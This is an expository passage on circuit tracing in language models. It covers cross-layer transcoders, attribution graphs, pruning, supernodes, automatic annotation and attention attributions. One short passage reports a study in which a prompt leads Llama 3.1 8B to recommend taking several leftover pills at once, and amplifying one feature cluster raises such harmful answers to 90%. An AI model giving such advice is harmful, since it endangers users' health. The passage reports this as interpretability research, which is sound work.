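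The fixed connections also allow a stricter test, in which researchers guess what a feature represents without seeing any text that activates it. Dunefsky and colleagues did this in nine case studies of features in GPT-2 small. To interpret features in the first layer, they calculated which tokens would activate each one most. For one feature, the top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests Eastern European surnames. They traced a feature in the ninth layer back to features for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening parenthesis. From this they guessed that it was active on semicolons in academic citations, such as the one between two authors in parentheses. The texts that activated it most confirmed the guess.

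Dunefsky and colleagues then returned to GPT-2 small's circuit for comparing years, in which the layer 10 MLP is important. Its most variable transcoder features each respond to a range of starting years and promote the years that follow. When they kept only a few units of the layer, up to 23 features performed better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature, which promotes all years about equally, caused a sharp drop in performance. Even the full transcoder performed worse than the original MLP, so its features only approximately explain how the layer compares years.

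### Cross-layer transcoders

Using a separate transcoder for each layer still produces many near-duplicate features. In many language models, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so information written early makes up a smaller share of the stream unless later layers amplify it. Per-layer transcoders then need a separate feature for the same concept in each layer that amplifies it, and all of these features appear in the graph.

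Crosscoders address this by learning one set of features for several layers at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced them in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, which they call a preliminary note. Crosscoders can also share features between different models. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) discusses using them to compare versions of a model from different stages of training, which is difficult with a separate SAE for each version.

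Ameisen and colleagues combined this idea with transcoders. Each feature in their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ contains the activities of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the prediction of the MLP output $y^{\ell}$. JumpReLU sets an activity to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The prediction for layer 3 is the sum of what the features of layers 1, 2 and 3 write there. A feature has a different decoder direction for each layer it writes to, so it can represent "Copenhagen" and still write something different to each layer.

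The training loss is the sum of two terms:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

$N$ is the number of features per layer, and $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ joined into one long vector. The constants $\lambda$ and $c$ control how strong the penalty is and how quickly it levels off. The function tanh rises from zero towards one. When the expression in parentheses doubles from 3 to 6, the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ only rises from 0.995 to 0.99999, so making a strongly active feature more active barely increases the penalty. The penalty therefore roughly counts active features instead of adding up their activities as the SAE penalty above does.

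Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was a commercial model at the time. They started at 300,000 features in total and got more accurate reconstructions as they added more. The largest CLTs had these properties:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features across all layers | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
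| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalized reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

In the smaller model, fewer than one feature in 100,000 is active on a typical token, few enough that a person can hope to read the result. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Haiku is three times as large but leaves almost twice as much of the MLP output unexplained.

### How often the replacement model gives the same answer

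The replacement model is the original model with every MLP output replaced by the CLT's prediction. It keeps the original attention layers, which compute new attention patterns from the altered vectors. Errors can build up from layer to layer because the CLT was trained on the original model's activations, but its inputs now include errors from its own earlier predictions.

With the largest CLT, the replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues sampled these prompts from public text but kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excludes every case where the original was wrong, as well as easy cases, such as the second half of a common phrase, on which the two models would probably agree more often. The 50% therefore doesn't estimate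 agreement on ordinary text, and it doesn't apply to Haiku.

Agreement was lower for smaller CLTs and for per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features. Even at 50% agreement, the replacement model differs from the original too often to be used in its place on an arbitrary prompt. To build an attribution graph for a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the part of each MLP output that the replacement model does not reproduce, so that the two models' outputs match on that prompt.

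### Parameters and training cost

A per-layer transcoder has one encoder vector and one decoder vector per feature. A CLT also has one encoder vector per feature, but its average number of decoder vectors per feature is about half the number of layers in the model, or 8.5 for a model with 16 layers. With 65,536 features per layer and 2,048 numbers per vector, the per-layer transcoders for that model have about 4.3 billion weights in total, and the CLT has about 20.4 billion.

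The comparison is closer when both use the same training compute, because a CLT needs fewer features to reach a given quality. Ameisen and colleagues report that CLTs then did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about equally well on others. A CLT also needs more communication between processors. Ameisen and colleagues spread the features over many processors and combine the partial predictions for every layer at each step. Each processor does the same amount of calculation as for per-layer transcoders, but the amount of data sent between processors is multiplied by the number of layers.

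These demands initially made CLTs hard to train outside large companies. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present an open-source library that also splits the features across processors. They used it to train a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on one machine with eight H100 graphics processors. The table compares this with Ameisen and colleagues' estimates for two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

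| Language model | Features | Training tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (actual run) | 1.05 million | 300 million | 136 |
| Gemma 2 2B (estimate) | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B (estimate) | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 |

The estimates assume that the processors run at half their maximum speed. The larger Gemma model requires about 18 times as much compute as the smaller one, because the model, the CLT and the training data are all larger.

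Storage can be as much of an obstacle as computing time. Saving the activations of all layers for the Llama run would have taken about 20 terabytes. Draye and colleagues reduced this to about 4 terabytes by rounding the numbers to eight bits and compressing them, but the rounding introduced an error of 12.5%. They also sped up the decoder by looking up only the vectors of active features instead of multiplying by the whole matrix. For a dictionary as large as the one for Llama, this is faster once fewer than around 100 features are active, which happened a third of the way through training in that run. Ameisen and colleagues had suggested such an optimization but had not implemented it.

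The library's CLTs explain about 70 to 80% of the variance in MLP outputs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Draye and colleagues also tried training directly for better attribution graphs instead of lower reconstruction error, but found the results unstable and noisy.

Per-layer transcoders remain a practical choice. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses them for Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes both images and text. Ameisen and colleagues also expect per-layer transcoders to give useful results, and suspect that a design that needs less compute could keep most of the benefits of cross-layer transcoders. All features could share one linear transformation from layer to layer, instead of each having its own decoder vector for every later layer.

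### Feature splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries reconstruct the model better, but their features are often narrower than the concepts a researcher has in mind, which is called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features covered fewer cases as the CLT grew. Some of these narrow features may have a clear meaning, such as a particular kind of sentence in which "during" comes next. But a "say during" feature found by tracing one prompt may not be active on another prompt that the model also completes with "during".

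Feature absorption leaves gaps in a general feature because a more specific one takes over some of its cases. Ameisen and colleagues describe a feature that could end up meaning "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". The sparsity penalty encourages this. If "city" and "New York" are perpendicular directions of length one, and the vector for New York is their sum, two separate features reproduce it perfectly with an activity of 1 each, for a penalty of 2. A single New York feature that points halfway between them also reproduces it perfectly, but with an activity of only 1.41, so training favors the version in which the city feature is inactive. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases from none to complete, as long as the more specific concept sometimes occurs.

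For tracing, absorption may be the more misleading of the two problems. If the city feature is missing from a graph about New York, a reader could conclude that the model doesn't treat New York as a city, when that information is inside the New York feature. A probe for cities has no sparsity penalty and could learn to recognize New York along with other cities.

A sensible feature can also be given the wrong label. For simple addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels against every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, a complete check that few other topics allow. They found that they had made many mistakes when they relied on example texts. One feature seemed to represent any sum ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

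Their main workaround for splitting is to group related features by hand into supernodes. This takes a lot of work, probably loses information, and makes graphs for different prompts harder to compare because each may contain different members of the same group. A smaller CLT would have broader features but capture less of the computation. Other researchers have proposed "Matryoshka" SAEs, in which small sets of features are nested inside larger ones and each set must reconstruct the vector on its own. This encourages the small sets to learn general concepts. "Meta-SAEs" break down the feature directions of an existing SAE to find what related features have in common. Ameisen and colleagues think a solution will need features at several levels of generality, so that "city" and "New York" can both be active on the same token.

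## How an attribution graph is computed and pruned

The replacement model's output often differs from the original model's, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement separately for each prompt they study. The attribution graph describes this corrected model, and pruning reduces the graph to a size a person can read.

### The local replacement model

The procedure starts with one ordinary run of the original model on the prompt, which supplies the residual stream, the attention patterns, the normalization divisors and the MLP outputs. The CLT reads the recorded stream to determine which features are active at each token. At every layer and position, the features predict the MLP output with some error, and the local replacement model adds that error back as a constant:

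$$y_c^{\ell} = \hat{y}_c^{\ell} + e_c^{\ell}$$

Here $c$ is the token position, $y$ the true MLP output and $\hat{y}$ the prediction. If the true output is (3, 1) and the features predict (2.6, 1.2), the error is (0.4, −0.2). Adding this error to the prediction gives the correct vector at each layer, so mistakes cannot build up from layer to layer.

The attention patterns and divisors also stay at their recorded values. The only remaining nonlinear step is the threshold that determines whether each feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues describe the result as a very large, fully connected neural network that spans all the tokens. Its output on the prompt matches the original model's by construction. They compare the network to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere.

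The graph of this network has four types of node:

- token embeddings, one for each token of the prompt
- active features, one for each position at which a feature is active
- error nodes, one for each MLP and position
- output logits, for the most probable next tokens

The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs and, with the largest CLT, averages 88 active features per token. A ten-token prompt therefore gives about 880 feature nodes and 170 error nodes.

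### What an edge measures

In the edge formula $A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$, the virtual weight $w_{s \to t}$ between two CLT features is

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}$$

The source, in layer $\ell_s$, has a separate decoder vector for each MLP output it writes to before the target's layer $\ell_t$. The matrix $J$ describes how the residual stream and the attention heads carry these vectors to the target's position. The target's encoder vector $W_{\text{enc},t}$ then determines how much the arriving vectors raise or lower the target's input.

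Because the attention patterns and divisors are constants, $J$ is a sum over paths. Each path moves up one layer at a time. At each layer, the vector either stays at its position in the residual stream, which leaves it unchanged, or goes through an attention head, which multiplies it by an attention weight and the head's OV matrix. The recorded divisors also rescale it. No path goes through an MLP, because features replace the MLPs. If one feature affects another through a third, the graph shows two edges.

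Suppose a source $s$ has an activity of 4, and the target $t$ is at a later token in the next layer. Only attention can connect the two positions. One head at $t$'s position gives $s$'s position an attention weight of 0.5. The head's OV matrix transforms $s$'s decoder vector, and the dot product of the result with $t$'s encoder vector is 1.0. The virtual weight is 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5, and the edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. A second head with an attention weight of 0.2 and a dot product of −0.5 would lower the virtual weight by 0.1 and the edge to 1.6. The graph would show only this total, not the separate contributions of 2.0 and −0.4 from the two heads.

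Leave out the second head, and suppose $t$ has two more incoming edges, 1.2 from a feature $u$ and −0.2 from an error node. Together they give $t$'s pre-activation, its total input before the threshold:

$$h_t = 2.0 + 1.2 - 0.2 = 3.0$$

If $t$'s input of 3.0 exceeds the threshold, its activity is also 3.0. The edges account for all of a feature's input, although part of it may come from an error node that nobody can interpret. They don't directly predict what happens when a source is removed. With a threshold of 1.5, removing $s$, which contributes 2.0, would reduce $t$'s input to 1.0 and switch $t$ off, so its activity would fall by 3.0 rather than 2.0.

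Ameisen and colleagues compute the edges one target at a time. They start a backward pass of the original model from the target's encoder vector and block gradients through the MLPs, attention patterns and normalization divisors. This gives a vector at every earlier layer and position. The dot product of the vector at a source's layer and position with the source's decoder vector is that source's contribution per unit of activity. One backward pass provides all the edges into a target, so the computation needed for a graph grows in proportion to the number of active features. For logits, the unembedding column replaces the encoder vector. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing stops there.

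On longer prompts, researchers sometimes save time by starting at the logits and always expanding the nodes that seem to influence the logits most. They stop after a set number of nodes and count the unexplored ones as errors.

Attribution patching also uses backward passes, but only estimates effects. Direct effects in an attribution graph are exact as long as the attention patterns and divisors keep their recorded values, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*.

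### Influence over several steps

A feature with a weak edge to the output can still matter through other features. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for the node it enters. The absolute edges into $t$ add up to 3.4, so $s$ gets a share of 0.588, $u$ 0.353 and the error node 0.059. Suppose the same step gives the logit 0.7 from $t$, 0.2 from $u$ and 0.1 from $s$. Multiplying the shares along each path and adding up the paths gives each node's influence on the logit:

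| Node | Directly | Through $t$ | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 0.7 | – | 0.700 |
| $s$ | 0.1 | 0.7 × 0.588 = 0.412 | 0.512 |
| $u$ | 0.2 | 0.7 × 0.353 = 0.247 | 0.447 |
| Error node | 0 | 0.7 × 0.059 = 0.041 | 0.041 |

The direct edge from $u$ is twice as strong as the one from $s$, but $s$ has more influence overall.

For a whole graph, let $A$ be the matrix of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Its square contains the strengths of all two-step paths, its cube those of all three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix adds them up:

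$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Edges always lead towards the output, so no path can loop and the sum has finitely many terms. The logit's row of $B$ contains the totals in the table. If the graph has several logits, Ameisen and colleagues average their rows, weighted by each token's probability.

Taking absolute values discards the sign of each effect. If one source raised $t$'s input by 5 and another lowered it by 5, the two effects would cancel, yet both sources would get a large share. A high influence score means that strong paths connect a node to the output, but the node may have made the answer less likely.

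### Pruning nodes and edges

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes first, ranking them by influence and keeping the top ones as long as their combined share is no more than 80% of the total. In the toy case, the influences add up to 1.7. Node $t$ has 41% of this, and $t$ and $s$ together have 71%. Adding $u$ would raise the share to 98%, so only $t$ and $s$ stay. The cut is less abrupt in a real graph, where hundreds of nodes each have a small share.

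They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the input to a node by that node's influence, and keep the highest-scoring edges until their scores add up to 98% of the total. An edge that supplies 60% of the input to a node with an influence of 0.01 scores 0.006. An edge that supplies 5% of the input to a node with an influence of 0.7 scores 0.035, so it is more likely to be kept.

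Pruning with these thresholds typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. They use the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", to show the effect of changing the node threshold. Completeness measures how much of the nodes' input the graph explains.

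| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 0.17 to completeness but more than quadruples the number of nodes. Many graphs are larger than this one and still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges after pruning.

### Completeness, replacement and path length

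The completeness score is the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, averaged over the graph with more weight given to influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. After pruning, removed nodes count as errors in both scores.

In the toy case, if $s$ and $u$ get all of their input from tokens, the replacement score of the unpruned graph is 0.512 + 0.447, or about 0.96. If half of $s$'s input came from error nodes instead, the score would fall to 0.70. Completeness would fall only from 0.98 to 0.89 (counting the logit with a weight of 1), because the error nodes feeding into $s$ lower the score for $s$ but not for $t$.

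The difference matters when comparing transcoders. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report these scores:

| Transcoders | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Nodes in the two graphs have nearly the same share of their input explained, but far less of the influence in the per-layer graph traces back to the prompt. Longer paths would have this effect, because errors account for some of the input at each step. If every node got 20% of its input from errors, 64% of the influence would remain after two steps and 41% after four.

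Per-layer graphs have longer paths. Average path length is the number of steps from a token embedding to the output, weighted by each path's influence. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark", it was 3.7 with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT. The per-layer graph contains a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. In the CLT graph, features in layer 1 replace the whole chain.

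A short path is easier to read and has fewer places where a missing feature could break it. But in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other in later layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this reinforcement. The original model may also amplify "Copenhagen" from layer to layer, in which case the simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism.

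Other groups have also compared transcoders by replacement score, including in tests on GPT-2 that Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report in a 2025 overview by researchers from five organizations. CLTs generally scored higher than per-layer transcoders with a similar number of parameters, though not dramatically. Imitating the model more closely did not always improve the graph. Adding a linear shortcut to per-layer transcoders reduced their reconstruction error but did not raise the replacement score. Further training brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's, but it didn't raise the score either.

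The overview also compares sparser transcoders with heavier pruning as ways to get a small graph. Combining the two worked best, using transcoders with roughly five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have. For a graph with about 10 features per token, that means a transcoder with 50 to 100 active features per token.

### Supernodes and the "DAG" acronym

Ameisen and colleagues explain their graphs with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The organization is fictional, so the model probably has to construct the acronym from the words. Because "DAG" is a single token, the model must combine all three letters before it outputs anything.

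The pruned graph contains many features with similar roles. Three of them are active on "Digital" and respond to the word in different contexts or with different capitalization. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore group them into one supernode.

In the simplified graph, separate paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to features that promote the word's first letter in the right place, such as "say D_" and "say _A". These feed into "say DAG", partly through a "say DA_" group, and each group also has a direct edge to the output. Other features detect that the text is in an acronym and that the acronym already has its N. "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which positions the attention heads read from,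 which the graph doesn't explain.

An edge between two supernodes is an average over their members, with less weight for features that get most of their input from their own group. Suppose a group has two features. The first gets all of its input from outside the group, 40% of it from "Digital". The second gets only 10% of its input from outside, and half of that 10% comes from "Digital". The supernode's edge from "Digital" is then (1.0 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.05) / 1.1 = 0.37, compared with 0.225 for a plain average.

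Ameisen and colleagues have no fixed rule for grouping nodes. Depending on the claim they want to illustrate, they group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges. They generally want the members of a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering features by their decoder vectors or by their edges, but neither produced all the groups they needed. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", their Michael Jordan group includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. They kept it because it played the same role as the others on this prompt.

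They don't measure how much of the computation their final diagrams cover, because they leave out parts they consider boring, such as features for "this is a math problem". Birardi and Paulo (2025) give figures for another hand-made diagram in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. The diagram shows how Gemma 2 2B completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and groups 21 features into five supernodes. Its completeness is 0.70, but its replacement score is only 0.30, so most of the influence on the answer passes through something the diagram doesn't show.

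### Weights that hold for every prompt

An attribution graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds any two numbers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore call such graphs "execution traces". The fixed connections between transcoder features offer a more general view. For two CLT features at the same token, the connection through the residual stream is

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec}}^{s \to \ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

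This formula sums all the source's decoder vectors for layers below the target's, unlike the formula for per-layer transcoders. It leaves out the part of an edge that goes through attention, which varies from prompt to prompt.

Virtual weights are subject to interference because millions of features share the residual stream and their directions overlap. A feature for chess and one for tax law might have a large virtual weight between them by accident, but the weight has no effect if the two are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, and many led to features with no clear relation to games. They then examined the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion linked features that were never active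 together in the sample. Some of those pairs might be active together in other texts, so Ameisen and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

One way to reduce interference is to weight each connection by how the two features behave on real text:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

The name stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. The fraction is the source's average activity $a_i$, with each token weighted by the target's activity $a_j$. Suppose that on four tokens the source's activities are 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the target's are 3, 1, 0 and 0. The fraction is then 1.5, so a virtual weight of 0.4 becomes 0.6. A virtual weight of 5 between features that are never active together becomes zero.

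This made more of the game feature's strongest connections interpretable. However, it gave high scores to some connections with tiny virtual weights, so the ranking depends heavily on which features tend to occur together. It also handles inhibition badly, because if one feature always prevents another from activating, the two never occur together and the score is zero, however strong the inhibition.

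Restricting the analysis to a narrow topic worked better. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections then made sense. Features for one of the two numbers feed into "lookup table" features for combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. The lookup table features feed into features for sums, such as any sum ending in 5.

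The intermediate features are necessary because a transcoder feature adds up its inputs before applying its threshold. Let $h(x, y)$ be a feature's input for the sum $x + y$ when it reads the two numbers separately. Then

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to exceed its threshold on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But then it would also exceed the threshold on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so no feature can detect a sum in a single step this way.

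The argument also applies to neurons, but it doesn't show that the original model uses the same lookup table. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs don't seem to recover this structure. The researchers suggest that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes, because training rewards them for preserving information but not geometry.

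### The circuit-tracer library

Researchers outside Anthropic can make attribution graphs with *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library by two Anthropic research fellows and their mentors. The library computes and displays graphs, and lets users change a feature's activity to see how the model responds. It initially supported only per-layer transcoders, and later supported CLTs too. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, also runs the library, so people can use it without their own hardware. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs there by the time of the 2025 overview.

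PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, which comes from a copy of the original repository, lists a later version. This version supports models such as Qwen 3 with up to 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with up to 27 billion. By default, it traces back from ten logits, or fewer if those cover 95% of the probability, and includes up to 7,500 feature nodes. It uses the same pruning thresholds as Ameisen and colleagues.

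Lindsey and colleagues report that the library and independent implementations reproduced many of the original findings, mostly on smaller models. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma 2 2B first activates Texas features and then features that promote "Austin". But its graph also contains direct paths from Dallas to Austin, so the model doesn't rely on the intermediate step alone. In many other graphs, error nodes were so common that researchers could not trace the important parts.

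Hanna and Ameisen used the library to study whether Qwen 3 models plan ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it can write "accountant". In the graph for the 14-billion-parameter model, accountant features feed into features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen also measured, across many prompts, the share of influence on the output that went through such planning features. When the right article was "an", this share tended to be larger if the model chose correctly. It was never large, presumably because much of the graph concerns the need for an article, whether "a" or "an".

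### Automatic annotation

Labeling and grouping the nodes of one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave the job to a language model, GPT-5 mini. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model describes each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses.
2. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, together with the prompt and the top three predictions, and forms named supernodes.
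3. It assigns the other features in batches of 50, or leaves them out if they seem irrelevant.
4. It checks the result, merging equivalent groups and moving misplaced features.

A graph with 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents, and one with about 585 features costs about 60 cents.

Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. They gave a language model a group's description and asked it which of ten feature descriptions belonged to a member of that group. It chose correctly 66.6% of the time for human groups and 80.8% for automatic groups of roughly similar size. This test favors the automatic method, which had sorted the features by such descriptions. In another test, the model had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated members of the group. It scored 81.8% for human groups, 81.7% for automatic ones and 54.7% for random ones. Both tests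 measure whether a group has a coherent topic, but not whether its members have the same function in the graph.

On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the method found a supernode for the intermediate state or country 97 times. In two of the other three graphs, it overlooked suitable features, and the third contained none. Suppressing these supernodes generally made the correct answer less likely and doubling their activity made it more likely, so they did affect the answer. This test was needed because GPT-5 mini was given each question and could probably have inferred from it that a group such as "Texas" belonged in the graph.

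Patel and colleagues also annotated 1,000 graphs for snippets of Wikipedia and had another model select ten for people to read. Two were interesting. In one, Gemma 2 2B completed "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text mentions no water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers interpret this as planning, but that interpretation would need further tests.

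The method ignores the edges between features, as well as each feature's layer and position. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to reveal the structure researchers had found by hand. Two other methods rely less on descriptions of individual features.

Birardi and Paulo measure each feature's activation on four or five related prompts and group the features by fixed rules. For example, one feature is active on "is" in the Dallas prompt and on "as" and "the" in the related prompts, often just before "capital", so the rules label it "Say (capital)". The Dallas prompt alone could have suggested that it detects the word "is". The method grouped 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight supernodes, with a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. Both scores are higher than the hand-made diagram's, but that diagram used only 21 features.

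In a more direct comparison, Birardi and Paulo took prompts about the 49 other states and tried to change the answer to "Austin" by suppressing one state's features and amplifying Texas features. This worked for 40 states when the Texas feature groups came from their method and for 38 when the groups came from the human diagram. It never worked with random features.

*ADAG* groups neurons rather than transcoder features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, calculate how much each input token contributes to a neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output. They cluster neurons that are similar in both respects, so a neuron that promotes "Austin" should not end up with one that suppresses it. Language models then write descriptions of each cluster and test how well those descriptions predict its measured inputs and effects. For eight groups that people had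 selected by hand, these predictions correlated with the measured values as follows:

| Description written by | Inputs | Effects on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 0.779 | 0.648 |
| Language model | 0.774 | 0.812 |

A researcher still has to choose the number of clusters. Arora and colleagues used 20 to study a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B to recommend taking several leftover pills at once. The user in the prompt calls the model's advice "ridiculous". One cluster responded to that word, and doubling the cluster's activity raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 90%.

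## How attention chooses which tokens to read

Because attribution graphs freeze the attention patterns, they cannot show why a head read from one token and not another. Ameisen and colleagues mostly picked case studies where this limitation did little harm, but they report that it made their graphs "essentially useless" for many other prompts.

### "Aunt Sally" and the multiple-choice question

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the attribution graph, strong edges run from "Sally" features at the first mention to features that promote "Sally" at the last token, and to the output. These edges are correct, but they don't show why the attention heads copied "Sally" rather than one of the dozen or so other tokens in the prompt.

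Researchers had already explained the behavior in models with only two attention layers. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the vector at "Sally" records that "Aunt" came just before it. At the second "Aunt", an induction head in the next layer gives a high weight to positions that follow an earlier "Aunt", so it reads from "Sally" and raises that token's logit. The first head works by changing where the second one reads, and freezing the attention patterns removes this connection. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could be seen as a step backwards in this respect.

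A multiple-choice prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The attribution graph traces this answer back to the letter "B" and to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model recognized 1945 as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues then found three features that seem to be active on the correct option of such questions, and interventions showed that these features were important. They guessed that one head copies "B" to the position of "1945", and that a later head reads from that position because of the "correct answer" features. Alternatively, the model could mark "B", "1945" and the tokens around them with a shared label and use it to attend directly to the letter. They couldn't tell from the graph which explanation was right.

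### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

A head's attention score, before softmax, is bilinear. This means that it is linear in the vector at the reading position (the query side) if the other vector stays fixed, and linear in the vector at the position it reads from (the key side) if the first one does. Suppose an SAE rewrites the two vectors as $x_i = \sum_p f_p u_p$ and $x_j = \sum_q g_q u_q$, where $f$ and $g$ are activities and $u$ are feature directions. The score then splits into one term per pair:

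$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \sum_p \sum_q f_p\, g_q\, \frac{u_p W_{QK}\, u_q^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The sums are exact if they include the SAE's constant vector and its error as extra components, each with an activity of 1. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) call the terms in these sums QK attributions. Ge and colleagues had already described individual features that form an important attention pattern, but Kamath and colleagues made the calculation a regular part of attribution graphs.

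One of their prompts changes the aunt's name to "Mary Sue" and ends in "Aunt Mary", which Haiku completes with "Sue". The table uses two query-side and two key-side features from this prompt, with invented numbers. On the query side, at the last "Mary", the "Mary" feature has an activity of 2 and the feature for names of aunts and uncles has 3. On the key side, at "Sue", the "token after Mary" feature has an activity of 4 and the feature for names of aunts and uncles has 1. Each cell is the product of the two features' activities and the weight between them.

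| Query side | Key side: "token after Mary" | Key side: name of aunt or uncle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 2 × 4 × 0.5 = 4.0 | 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Name of aunt or uncle | 3 × 4 × (−0.05) = −0.6 | 3 × 1 × 0.6 = 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Total | 3.4 | 2.0 | 5.4 |

As in the real case, two pairs account for most of the score and the cross terms are weak. The head combines two independent matches, so no single query feature or key feature explains why it reads from "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found further pairs on this prompt, including one between the constant term on the query side and general name features. This pair suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is.

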